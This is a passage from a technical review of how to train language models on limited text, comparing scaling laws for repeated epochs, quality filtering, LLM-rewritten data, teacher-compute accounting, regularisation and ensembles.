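A developer with a fixed corpus and growing compute can enlarge the model or train for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues advised doing both but increasing epochs slightly faster than model size. Lovelace and colleagues advise using larger models and, beyond some amount of compute, fewer epochs. They tested this by training the configurations each formula predicts to be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, their formula gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which reached a perplexity of 17.7. Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached 19.3.

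They trace the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues used constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which explained only 71% of the variance among their own one-epoch models. Constants fitted to those models explain 99%, and with them the 2023 formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

That account of the formula is convincing, but the 2023 study also included a direct test. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters, trained for more epochs, beat a model of the size that the Chinchilla law suggested. The two runs had almost the same z, about 2.1 and 2.2, so by Chai and Xiong's measure overfitting hurt them about equally. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but it is the only comparison of this kind near that scale, and it used several hundred times as much compute as the tests by Lovelace and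 colleagues.

Chai and Xiong instead conclude from their fitted curves that, for a fixed corpus, model size and the number of epochs should grow together, each roughly with the square root of compute. With 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and more compute raises it. However, they considered only models with at least 5 training tokens per parameter. The 2.2-billion-parameter model that performed so well in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments trained on about 0.7 tokens per parameter, far below that minimum, and with some weight decay. Training very large models briefly on scarce text may therefore be a viable option that Chai and Xiong could not have found in their experiment.

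### Whether repeats gain or lose value with more tokens per parameter

In Chai and Xiong's measurements, repeats are worth more when a model trains on more tokens per parameter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports the opposite. Its Harvard and MIT team trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters for up to 64 epochs and used the effective-data formula, but let R* vary:

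R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

K is a constant. At a given model size, ten times more unique tokens per parameter cuts R* by a factor of 2.6, and making the model ten times larger with the same number of unique tokens per parameter cuts it by about as much. By extrapolation, the team recommends four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on roughly 20 unique tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or larger corpora. They also fitted the same formula to paraphrased text, whose value fell even faster.

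The two studies count tokens per parameter differently, since Chai and Xiong include repeats. But for a given number of epochs the two counts rise together, so the difference in counting doesn't explain the conflict. The studies also conflict over model size. Multiplying out the formula for R* gives K × U^(−0.42) × N^0.01, so the value of repeats depends on the amount of unique text and hardly at all on model size. If that were true in general, larger models trained on the same billion tokens would not have reached their lowest loss so much sooner than smaller ones.

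One possible cause is how the Harvard and MIT team calculated the value of a repeat. They fitted the Chinchilla law to one-epoch runs and then solved it for the effective tokens of each repeated run. As they acknowledge, any error in the one-epoch fit affects the value of the repeats. The fit was typically off by about 4% of the loss. In the worked example with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, an error of that size changes the effective tokens by a factor of two or more. When Chai and Xiong calculated values from a fitted law in the same way, they found no consistent trend in their own data, and the rise appeared only when they used measured curves.

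Weight decay is another possible cause. The Harvard and MIT team tuned it and tried values up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Without weight decay, models with little text per parameter overfit badly, which makes repeats less valuable, and these are the models for which Chai and Xiong found repeats to be worth little. Strong weight decay might restore most of that value, which would remove the upward trend or perhaps even reverse it.

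*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives Chai and Xiong some theoretical support. It analyses repeated training in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and reaches the conclusion in its title. For training without weight decay, the measured curves are the better evidence, and the value of repeats probably rises with tokens per parameter. For training with well-tuned weight decay, which is what a developer short of text should use, the question is open. Repeating Chai and Xiong's experiment with tuned weight decay, and again reading the values off measured curves, would do much to settle it.

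## Formulas that combine quality and repetition

A developer who runs out of well-filtered text can train on it again, or loosen the filter and add lower-quality text. The earlier break-even values for filters assumed that a model trains on each kept token once. If good text keeps most of its value over several passes, a strict filter loses less than those values imply. The better choice depends on how fast repeated text loses value and how much worse the added text is.

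### Ten passes over the best tenth

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text with one pass over a pool ten times larger, filtered only by the RefinedWeb rules, so both models trained on the same number of tokens. The ten passes gave higher CORE scores at several compute budgets. In the largest run, a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

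This worked only with stronger weight decay. At the default setting, the largest model scored 0.550 after one pass over 252 billion DCLM-Baseline tokens, but 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as many tokens. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. The team suggests raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, although at ten passes, tripling it gave a lower score (0.513) than doubling it.

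CORE favors the filtered text here, because DCLM-Baseline's makers chose their classifier using the same score. The comparison also stops at one pass over the larger pool. Mohri and colleagues let every version of the text repeat as many times as was helpful, and their larger models eventually did best with no filter. Fang and colleagues similarly think that when text is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the broader pool would probably beat very many over the narrow one. In their runs, the narrow pool already lost when it held too few unique tokens for the size of the model.

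A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues ranked documents by quality and selected 138 billion tokens to train models with 7 billion parameters. When they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, using the highest-ranked documents once each worked best, with a CORE score of 46.1 against 44.4 for random selection. When they could choose from only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, giving the best documents up to five copies and weaker ones fewer worked slightly better (41.2) than giving every chosen document the same number of copies (40.4).

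### A half-life for each pool

The first scaling law to cover both quality and repetition came from research on models that match images with captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that kept the best-matching 10%. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered pairs was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on all the pairs. Beyond about 450 million samples, or 35 passes over the filtered pairs, training on all the pairs gave better results.

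They describe the error of a model that has seen n samples as

error = a × n^b + d

where b is negative and d is the error that remains with unlimited data. The best tenth of the pairs had a b of −0.18, so each doubling of n cut the avoidable error by 12%. The fourth-best tenth had a b of −0.10, and a doubling cut it by 7%. Repetition weakens b, which on the k-th pass becomes

b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/H)

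where H is the half-life in passes. After the fourth pass, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth on its first, which implies a half-life of roughly four passes.

For a mixture of equal pools, Goyal and colleagues average the values of b and multiply each half-life by the number of pools. This lets them predict the results of mixtures without training on them. The best choice was the top 10% up to 100 million samples (about eight passes), the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

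The rule for half-lives relies on this kind of training comparing each image with the captions of other images, so that a larger pool supplies many more new comparisons. Language models aren't trained on such comparisons, so neither the rule nor the constants should carry over to text. The qualitative result, that the best filter becomes less strict as training gets longer, has held up better.

### A quality term in the scaling law

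Subramanyam and colleagues put quality into the Chinchilla law itself:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g)

Q is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse. The researchers controlled Q by taking a chosen share of the documents in C4 and replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. When a quarter of the documents are spoiled this way, Q is 0.75. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of Q, and repeated each run three times. The fit gave b = 0.396 and g = 0.401.

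They take the low value of g as a sign that language models tolerate corruption well, because statistical theory predicts an exponent of 1 or more. But the theory is about effective data. In their law, D tokens of quality Q are equivalent to

D × Q^(g/b)

clean tokens, and g/b is 1.01. A corpus with half its documents spoiled is therefore worth half as much, as if the spoiled documents were blank. In a parallel experiment on translation, the ratio was 0.69, so the same corpus would keep 62% of its value.

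Their published losses also show that the multiplier changes with scale. By a curve drawn through the three clean results, the half-spoiled corpus is worth 50% as much as the clean one at 0.1 billion tokens, 49% at 1 billion and 34% at 10 billion. The fitted law underestimates the damage at the largest size, predicting a rise in loss of 0.050 when the measured rise was 0.087. Perhaps junk takes up capacity that such a small model needs by that point, which would fit what Mohri and colleagues found. The curve rests on only three points, but the shift is far larger than the differences between repeated runs.

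Subramanyam and colleagues suggest counting repetition as one more defect that lowers Q. This would make it possible to compare a second pass over the same text with lower-quality text, but their experiments include no repetition.

### Quality buckets on Common Crawl

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects of quality and repetition for real web text. The team, mostly at ByteDance, took 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and removed near-copies across all snapshots, which left 3.7 trillion. They scored each document with the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, averaged the two scores, and sorted the documents into six buckets: the top 5%, the next 15%, and four of 20% each.

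Their law treats training as the accumulation of information:

information = sum over buckets of f × M × ln K × (1 − e^(−λR/ln K))

K is the total number of training tokens, M is the number of unique tokens used from a bucket, and R is the average number of passes over them. The density f is the value of a bucket's text per token. It is 1 for the top bucket and shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.922), or about 0.4, with each step down. The rate λ sets how quickly repeats lose value. It is 0.140 × ln N + 0.018, where N here is the compute per token in FLOP, so larger models exhaust a text slightly sooner. Loss then follows from the total:

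loss = 3.7373 × information^(−0.0441)

Liu and colleagues fitted the constants to 27 runs, with nine models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on three mixtures. The richest mixture took 80% of its tokens from the top bucket, which meant repeating it 16 times. Of two models with 850 million parameters, the one trained on this mixture ended with a higher loss than the one trained on a mixture that repeated the top bucket about ten times.

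The constants give repeated text a plausible value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, unlimited passes over one bucket are worth about eight times as much as a single pass. This is close to the ceiling of 8.8 that Lovelace and colleagues found with the same weight decay.

The law predicted the loss of larger models, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. Because loss changes with only the 0.0441 power of information, these correspond to much larger errors in information, 3.5% and 24% respectively. On 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough to reject bad mixtures but not to choose reliably between good ones.

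### A worked allocation

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on the top two buckets of a 500-billion-token crawl, which hold 25 billion good tokens and 75 billion weaker ones. Let c = λ/ln K, where K is the number of training tokens. With Liu and colleagues' constants, λ is about 3.45, so c is 0.136 for a budget of 100 billion tokens and 0.128 for 500 billion.

If a good token is worth 1 on its first pass, it is worth e^(−c(k − 1)) on its k-th. A weaker token is worth 0.40 on its first pass, so adding weaker text becomes worthwhile once the value of a repeated good token falls below 0.40, which happens on the eighth pass. Seven passes over the 25 billion good tokens make 175 billion, so for training budgets below that, the good corpus alone is best.

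The following table gives the value of several allocations in effective tokens, with the good corpus as the reference.

| Budget | Allocation | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 4 passes over the good text | 82 billion |
| 100 billion | 2 passes over the good text, 50 billion weaker tokens once | 67 billion |
| 500 billion | 20 passes over the good text | 192 billion |
| 500 billion | 5 passes over both | 216 billion |
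| 500 billion | 10.4 passes over the good text, 3.2 over the weaker | 237 billion |

Broadening the filter would reduce the value by about a fifth at 100 billion tokens, but it adds 23% at 500 billion. In the best allocation, another pass over either text would add the same value per token, here about 0.26. The third bucket is worth only 0.16 per token, so the developer should still leave it out.

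The best allocation spends 52% of the training tokens on the good text and 48% on the weaker text. Liu and colleagues' own search for this case, which tried 100,000 random mixtures and never let a lower bucket outweigh a higher one, gave 49.6% and 49.2%. (The calculation assumes that the logarithm of K is the natural one, which fits their published mixtures much better than the logarithm to base 10.)

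When to add the weaker text depends heavily on how much worse it is. If it were worth 0.8 times as much as the good text, the developer should add it before the third pass over the good text, but if it were worth only 0.1 times as much, the developer should make eighteen passes over the good text first.

The formula probably underestimates the harm from repetition at the high budget. Like the basic repetition formula, it cannot predict that further passes will raise the loss. Twenty passes over 25 billion tokens, with only 3.6 unique tokens per parameter, could easily raise it. The real advantage of broadening would then be larger than 23%.

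Even so, by the law's formula, the 23% corresponds to a loss only 0.9% lower, which is about the size of the law's largest prediction error. The law is more useful for estimating roughly where broadening starts to help than for choosing the exact mixture.

### Scarce text mixed with plentiful text

Often the weaker text is so plentiful that it never repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case at Apple with more than 2,000 runs and models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a scarce target text, such as German, mathematics or highly rated web pages, with generic text. If a share h of the D training tokens comes from U unique target tokens, the target text repeats r = hD/U times. Their law is

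effective tokens = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × (1 + r1 × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r1)))

L = E + A/(effective tokens)^a + g × h

The first term counts the generic tokens in full. The second applies the basic repetition formula to the target tokens, where r1 sets how soon repeats stop helping. The constant τ is the value of a fresh target token relative to a generic one, so it plays the same role as the density f in *InfoLaw*. The term g × h is a penalty that rises with the target's share.

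Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of repeats for the target text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. The target text can usefully be repeated far more times than a whole corpus can, because the model also keeps seeing new generic text. The best share of target text was often small, such as 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters and 50 million German tokens.

One set of experiments tested whether to repeat the same text or loosen the filter to admit more. With only 26 million tokens in the top 1% of pages, a band from the 95th to the 99th percentile gave the lowest loss early on, but a band from the 90th to the 99th overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion, the best loss was 2.33 with the broader band and 2.80 with the top 1%. With five times as much text in every band, the broader band took the lead at about 14 billion tokens, and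 with ten times as much, it had not done so by 30 billion. When the team cut overlapping selections to the same size, the stricter ones gave lower loss at every stage, so the broader band's advantage came from its size.

To test the law, they fitted it to the first half of each run and used the fit to predict the second half. The table gives the R² of the predictions, which is negative when a law does worse than guessing the average.

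| Law | German | Mathematics | Quality bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Same, with repeats counted as fresh text | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Decaying utility, after Goyal and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.55 | −0.64 |

The new law is clearly the best of the three at predicting loss, but its advantage in choosing a mixture is smaller. On the quality bands, its recommended share was typically wrong by a factor of 3, which is worse than the decaying-utility law's factor of 2.4. Across the main experiments, following the new law would typically have wasted 26% of the training tokens, compared with 31% for the decaying-utility law and 88% for counting repeats as fresh.

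The law's form may explain some of this. At a fixed share h, it also cannot predict a rising loss, but loss rose in many of the runs with a large share of scarce text.

### Whether quality is independent of the result

A law that uses data quality to predict results needs a measure of quality that does not come from those results. Only Subramanyam and colleagues set theirs entirely in advance, by choosing how many documents to spoil. However, their measure, Q, has no obvious meaning for ordinary web pages. For real text, they advise combining several signs of poor quality into a score, with weights that may come from preliminary training runs, and then checking that better scores go with better results, so the measure is no longer independent of the results.

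In the other three laws, a classifier or similarity score ranks the text before training, but fitting the law determines how much each rank is worth. Liu and colleagues measure the outcome as an average over five tests, so the factor of 0.4 between buckets applies to those tests. They include ARC and MMLU, where such classifiers help most, and HellaSwag, where DCLM-Baseline's classifier helped little. A developer who cared only about skills like those in HellaSwag should broaden the filter much sooner than in the worked example.

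Sedova and colleagues' quality experiments are more circular, because they measured loss on the same examples that had taught the classifier what good text looks like. Their τ therefore measures how useful text resembling those examples is for predicting them. This is sensible for German or mathematics, where the goal is to predict that kind of text, but questionable for general quality.

### Whether the constants carry over

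Some evidence suggests that constants stay about the same when the corpus changes. When Liu and colleagues refitted their law on RefinedWeb, the constant that sets the drop in value between buckets was 0.93 instead of 0.922. But RefinedWeb also comes from Common Crawl, and they sorted it in the same way, so the test is weak evidence about books, code or other languages. They also refitted λ for each model size instead of reusing their formula.

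Subramanyam and colleagues' results depended on the test text and the learning rate. Changing only the test text lowered the ratio g/b from 1.01 to 0.86, which raises the value of a half-spoiled corpus from 50% to 55%. g stayed near 0.39 at sensible learning rates but dropped to 0.18 when the rate was too high and to 0.04 when it was far too low.

Extrapolating to larger models is even harder. Sedova and colleagues fitted a version of their law to smaller models and used it to choose mixtures for the largest. These choices typically wasted 24% of the training tokens for mathematics and 58% for German.

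Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, show that the best repetition count for a small model can work badly for a larger one. They took 80% of the training tokens from a target corpus of 100 million tokens and the rest from generic text, so more passes over the corpus also meant longer training and more generic text. On mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8, but a model with 520 million had a loss about 0.5 lower with 8 passes, which took half the training. Reusing the best count from an 80-million-parameter model raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 on medical papers and by 2.49 on court opinions. The conditions were extreme, with only two or three training tokens per parameter at the best settings, and the penalty should be smaller when most of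 the text is fresh.

Wang and Kanamori's remedy is to use small models only to narrow the choice of pass count. For each corpus, they used models with 35 to 80 million parameters to pick three of seven possible pass counts before training anything larger. For both medical papers and court opinions, those three included the best of the seven at 200 million and at 520 million parameters. Training only those three at 520 million parameters would have taken 66% less compute than training all seven, even counting the small runs.

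## Rewritten text and training methods that stretch a fixed corpus

Besides choosing how often to repeat each document, a developer can get more out of existing text by having a language model rewrite it, so that each pass presents the same facts in different words, or by changing the training procedure so that the model overfits less. In some experiments, a rewritten token has been worth more than a fresh one, while a repeated token almost never is. Changes to the training procedure have improved models as much as training on roughly 4 to 13 times as much text would. Both approaches take a lot of compute, and published multipliers often don't account for all of it.

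### What rewriting adds to another pass

To rewrite a corpus, a developer sends each document to a language model with an instruction to paraphrase it, turn it into question-and-answer pairs, or put it in another form, such as a dialogue or a textbook chapter. Yandex illustrates this with two sentences about Saint Petersburg, which Peter I founded in 1703 and which remained Russia's capital until 1918. In one rewrite, a riverboat guide tells the story to tourists. Another imitates an old chronicle, and a third is a question about the century in which Peter founded the city.

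A model that trains on the same sentences twice can lower its loss by memorising their exact wording. Memorisation helps much less if the second pass uses a rewrite, so the model probably has to learn the facts. Rewriting can also pack facts more densely, clean up bad prose and imitate the style of test questions. The rewriting model may add information it learned elsewhere.

In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) directly compared training on rewritten text with a second pass over the same text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. In most runs, half the tokens came from a filtered part of RedPajama, and only the other half varied between runs.

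| Other 10 billion tokens | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5 |
| Fresh web text | 46.2 |
| Continuations written by a model | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the same text | 46.7 |
| Rewrites of lower-quality web text | 48.6 |
| Rewrites of the same text | 49.2 |

On these tests, rewriting the existing 10 billion tokens helped more than adding 10 billion new ones. The results for summaries suggest that denser text explains about a third of the gain over repetition. Style seems to explain less, since raising the share of naturally conversational pages from under 4% to 50% increased scores by only 0.9 points. The results for continuations are harder to interpret because, as the team points out, the model that wrote them was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training.

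The paper's headline multiplier is much larger, at 7.7. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40% rewritten text and 60% RedPajama, needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama alone. But RedPajama is lightly filtered, while the rewrites came from a selected part of DCLM, so the 7.7 includes the value of better source pages. Compared with a mix of RedPajama and Nvidia's rewritten text from Nemotron-CC, the multiplier was 2.7. The team works for DatologyAI, which sells data curation and has a commercial interest in a large multiplier.

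### The same method against stronger and weaker web text

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Hugging Face compared twelve rewriting prompts in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). Their models had 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 21 billion tokens. To test each prompt, they took half the tokens from FineWeb pages with high educational ratings and half from rewrites of such pages. Training on the highly rated pages alone gave an average score of 11.8 on twelve tests. With rewrites from eight earlier prompts, the averages ranged from 11.8 to 14.6. With four new prompts, which turn a page into a tutorial, a list of common questions, a table or a mathematics problem, they ranged from 14.3 to 15.3.

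DCLM scored 13.8 without any rewriting. Only one of the eight older prompts beat it, so switching to a better web corpus helped more than rewriting a weaker one with most of those prompts. The new prompts beat DCLM, but the tests include one on school mathematics and one on tables, which may favour the two best formats.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, measured loss instead of test scores. The team, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

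The web text in this comparison was unfiltered Common Crawl. In one prompt, the team asked for clear, well-organised English like Wikipedia's, which it likens to aggressive filtering, so a good filter might have produced part of the 5 to 10× multiplier. The mixtures also had a lower fitted loss floor than web text alone. As in the earlier example of a corpus with a lower floor, the multiplier should therefore grow with the amount of text, so no single figure describes it.

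Kang and colleagues also tested textbooks that a model had written from a few keywords, without a source document. Training on these alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. Rewriting keeps the facts and variety of the original documents, which probably explains much of the difference.

All three studies found that the rewriting model need not be large. With 1-billion-parameter students, Maini and colleagues got scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 from rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, even when the student had 6.2 billion. These results suggest that most of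 the benefit doesn't come from the rewriter's own knowledge, because larger rewriters should then have done clearly better.

### A ceiling on what a corpus can yield

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* is much less encouraging about large models. The Harvard and MIT team behind it had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write up to 16 versions of each document, as questions, mathematics problems, lists of common questions or tables. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on the originals and the rewrites together, and applied the effective-data formula for repetition, written as

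effective tokens = D + η × D'

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

D is the number of unique tokens in the original corpus, D' is the number of rewritten or repeated tokens, and r is D'/D. The token-effectiveness function η is the value of a rewritten or repeated token relative to a fresh one. It starts at 1 and falls as r grows. The product η × r never exceeds R*, so all D' of these tokens are worth at most R* × D fresh tokens.

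For repetition, the fitted ceiling falls slowly as models grow. For rewriting it falls steeply:

R* = K × (D/N)^(−1.52) × N^(−1.30)

K is a constant and N is the number of parameters. The published constants give these ceilings for a corpus with 20 unique tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 13.6 | 35 |
| 94 million | 8.5 | 8.0 |
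| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

The team divides training into three regimes. A run is compute-bound while more repeated or rewritten tokens still lower the loss. It becomes data-bound when those tokens have added as much as they can and only new text helps. It is model-bound when it has so much text that even new text barely helps, and it needs more parameters. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion unique tokens, the formula gives a limit of about 9 billion effective tokens from rewriting, and the run becomes data-bound after about two rewritten versions of the corpus. Repetition can add up to 48 billion effective tokens, most of them within about ten epochs.

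This conflicts with the results in *BeyondWeb*. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion unique tokens, the formula gives each token in a second pass the value of 0.89 fresh tokens, and each rewritten token the value of 0.65. In the experiment, rewritten text beat both a second pass and fresh text. The formula cannot predict that rewritten text will beat fresh text, because its η never exceeds 1.

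The measure of success may explain part of the conflict. The Harvard and MIT team fitted η to loss on held-out documents from their own corpus, Dolma 3, and a model trained on tables and lists of questions gets less practice at predicting ordinary web pages. The team did find the same relationship between loss and test scores for repeated and rewritten text, which counts against this explanation. But four of the five tests they scored by accuracy involve reading or continuing a passage, while *BeyondWeb* also tests science and general knowledge. The lower loss that Kang and colleagues found also fits this explanation, because they started from unfiltered text, which had more room for improvement.

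A ceiling on the gains from rewriting is plausible, because rewriting adds few facts to a corpus. The steep fall with model size is less certain, because it comes from models with at most 600 million parameters and one fairly small rewriter, and the 7-billion figure in the table is an extrapolation. Kang and colleagues did see a milder version of the trend, in which mixtures with two thirds rewritten text fell slightly behind those with one third as models grew.

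### Facts that wore off in longer training

Developers of large models already use rewriting. *BeyondWeb* names Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, along with Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5, as examples. This adoption shows that developers think rewriting is worth its cost, but it doesn't show how many effective tokens they get from it.

Yandex has published more detail than most. Its engineers picked encyclopedia pages they knew contained the answers to an internal test of facts, then trained an existing model further on different versions of those pages. Because the source pages stayed the same, the test measured how well the model learned facts rather than which facts were available.

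| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Repeated pages | 59.5 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 59.6 |
| Rewrites | 61.8 |
| Repeated pages and questions | 62.7 |
| Repeated pages and rewrites | 64.1 |
| Repeated pages, questions and rewrites | 66.4 |

Combining repeated pages, rewrites and questions gained 6.9 points over repetition alone. Questions alone gained almost nothing, but adding them to repeated pages and rewrites gained 2.3 points, so the formats seem to complement one another. The setting was unusually favourable, since every page contained an answer to a test question.

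When Yandex moved to much longer pretraining runs on a far larger corpus, the expected gains in factual knowledge did not appear, and some of the longer runs scored lower than the shorter ones. The engineers think each useful fact had become too rare among the other text. Adding epochs did not fix this. Yandex then rewrote about 30% of its wider collection of factual web pages, and scores on HardMultiQA, its harder test of facts, rose by about 3 points in a short run. A longer run with all the improvements to the corpus gained about 5 points, but better collection and filtering of pages also contributed.

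A multiplier measured in a short run on selected pages may therefore disappear in a full-scale run. If Yandex's explanation is right, the gain depends on how often a model is trained on each fact in different forms, so a developer who enlarges the corpus has to rewrite more of it to keep that frequency up.

Rewriting everything into one format can also teach a model to make mistakes. Yandex added question-and-answer pairs in which every answer about a person's age also gave dates of birth and death. After training on these pairs, the model could confuse ages with dates. When a prompt included one example mentioning Pushkin's birth year and then asked how old the writer Lermontov was, the model answered "1814", the year Lermontov was born. After Yandex's engineers varied the wording and context of the pairs, the problem disappeared in the examples they tested. *BeyondWeb* reports a related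 pattern in long training runs, where models trained on a single style of rewriting improved early and then levelled off.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Rewritten text depends on a model that somebody had to train. Epoch AI notes that researchers usually count only the compute for the new, smaller model, the student, and ignore the compute for the larger model used to train it. Its example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Counting only the student's compute makes this look like a saving of more than thirtyfold.

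A full account of a compute multiplier is

multiplier = C_old / (C_student + C_writing + s × C_teacher)

C_old is the compute the old text would have required, C_student is the compute used to train on the new text, and C_writing is the compute used to produce the rewrites. C_teacher is the compute used to train the rewriter, and s is the share of it charged to this run.

The 8-billion-parameter comparison in *BeyondWeb* shows how much this can matter. Suppose the rewriter also had 8 billion parameters, its developers trained it on 10 trillion tokens, and each rewrite was as long as its source. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter.

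| Compute counted | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.7 |
| Training the student and writing the text | 6.1 |
| Those two and all of the teacher's training | 0.02 |

Under these assumptions, about 66 such runs would have to share the teacher before their combined savings equaled the resources used to train it. That is plausible for a popular open model, and many students can also train on one rewritten corpus.

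For small models, the compute used to write the new text can determine whether rewriting is worthwhile. A rewriter with M parameters uses about 4M operations to read one source token and write a new one, while training a student with N parameters on the new token takes 6N. The Harvard and MIT team left writing out of their compute figures because it can happen separately from training. But with their rewriter, producing a token took almost twice as much compute as training their largest student on it, and about 80 times as much as training their smallest. Counting this compute therefore weakens the case for rewriting most for the smallest students, which are also the ones for which rewriting beat repetition. For a student with 70 billion parameters and a rewriter with 1 billion, writing would add only about 1% to the compute needed to train on each rewritten token.

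The right value of s depends on whether a developer is following or leading. A follower, meaning a developer trying to match models that others have already built, can download a strong open model and pay only to run it. Someone else has already paid to train that teacher, so the follower can set s to zero and still predict its own costs correctly. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from and has to train its own teacher. Epoch AI adds that learning from a larger model lets a developer reach a known level of ability with less compute, but doesn't open up higher levels. A multiplier that leaves out the teacher can therefore be a good guide to how fast followers catch up, but it is a much weaker guide to how fast the frontier moves.

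This objection is weaker for rewriting than for text that a model writes from memory. The facts in rewritten text come from the source documents, and small rewriters do about as well as large ones, so a frontier developer can use a model far weaker than the one it is training. These studies did not test whether that still works for student models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

The accounting should also include the rewriter's training data, not just its compute. Rewriters are often trained on trillions of tokens, and some of the knowledge from that training can leak into the rewrites. An experiment reported as using only 10 billion unique tokens may therefore draw on many more. The cleanest way to rule this out is to use a rewriter trained only on the student model's own corpus.

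### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, had it generate new text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model had a much lower loss than the first, even though the process used no outside text. Generated text can evidently help a model use its corpus better without adding any information to the corpus.

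Most of their work concerns training methods that generate no text at all. They asked how good a model can get from those 200 million tokens if compute is unlimited. With ordinary settings, extra epochs and extra parameters both eventually led to overfitting, and the best loss was 3.75. The first remedy was regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training text too closely. They raised weight decay to as much as 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. They also retuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Loss then fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, following

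L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore stop at 3.43. On the curve for ordinary training, reaching that loss would take 2.29 times as much text.

The second remedy was an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different document order, then averaged their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so averaging cancels part of the error. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the loss of 3.43 that regularisation alone could reach at any model size. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gave a limit of 3.17, equivalent to training on 5.17 times as much text.

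The best single model trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, achieved 2.09×, and the best ensemble, five models of that size, achieved 3.75×. These numbers are safer than 2.29× and 5.17×, which don't describe models that anyone trained. The 5.17× depends on an extrapolated curve fitted to the limits of other extrapolated curves.

The ensemble also takes a lot of compute. By the team's rule of thumb, each of the five members trains for 16 epochs, so together they make 80 passes over the corpus and use about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, 80 times as much as one member trained for a single pass. Each later prediction also takes five times as much compute as a single model's. Kim and colleagues could avoid most of this extra prediction compute by distillation, which trains one student model on the ensemble's output. A 300-million-parameter student trained on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the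 ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

Their largest multiplier, 17.5×, comes from training an existing model further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained once on 73 billion. Part of that gain comes from tuning only the smaller runs. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, while the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings.

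### Many models from one long run

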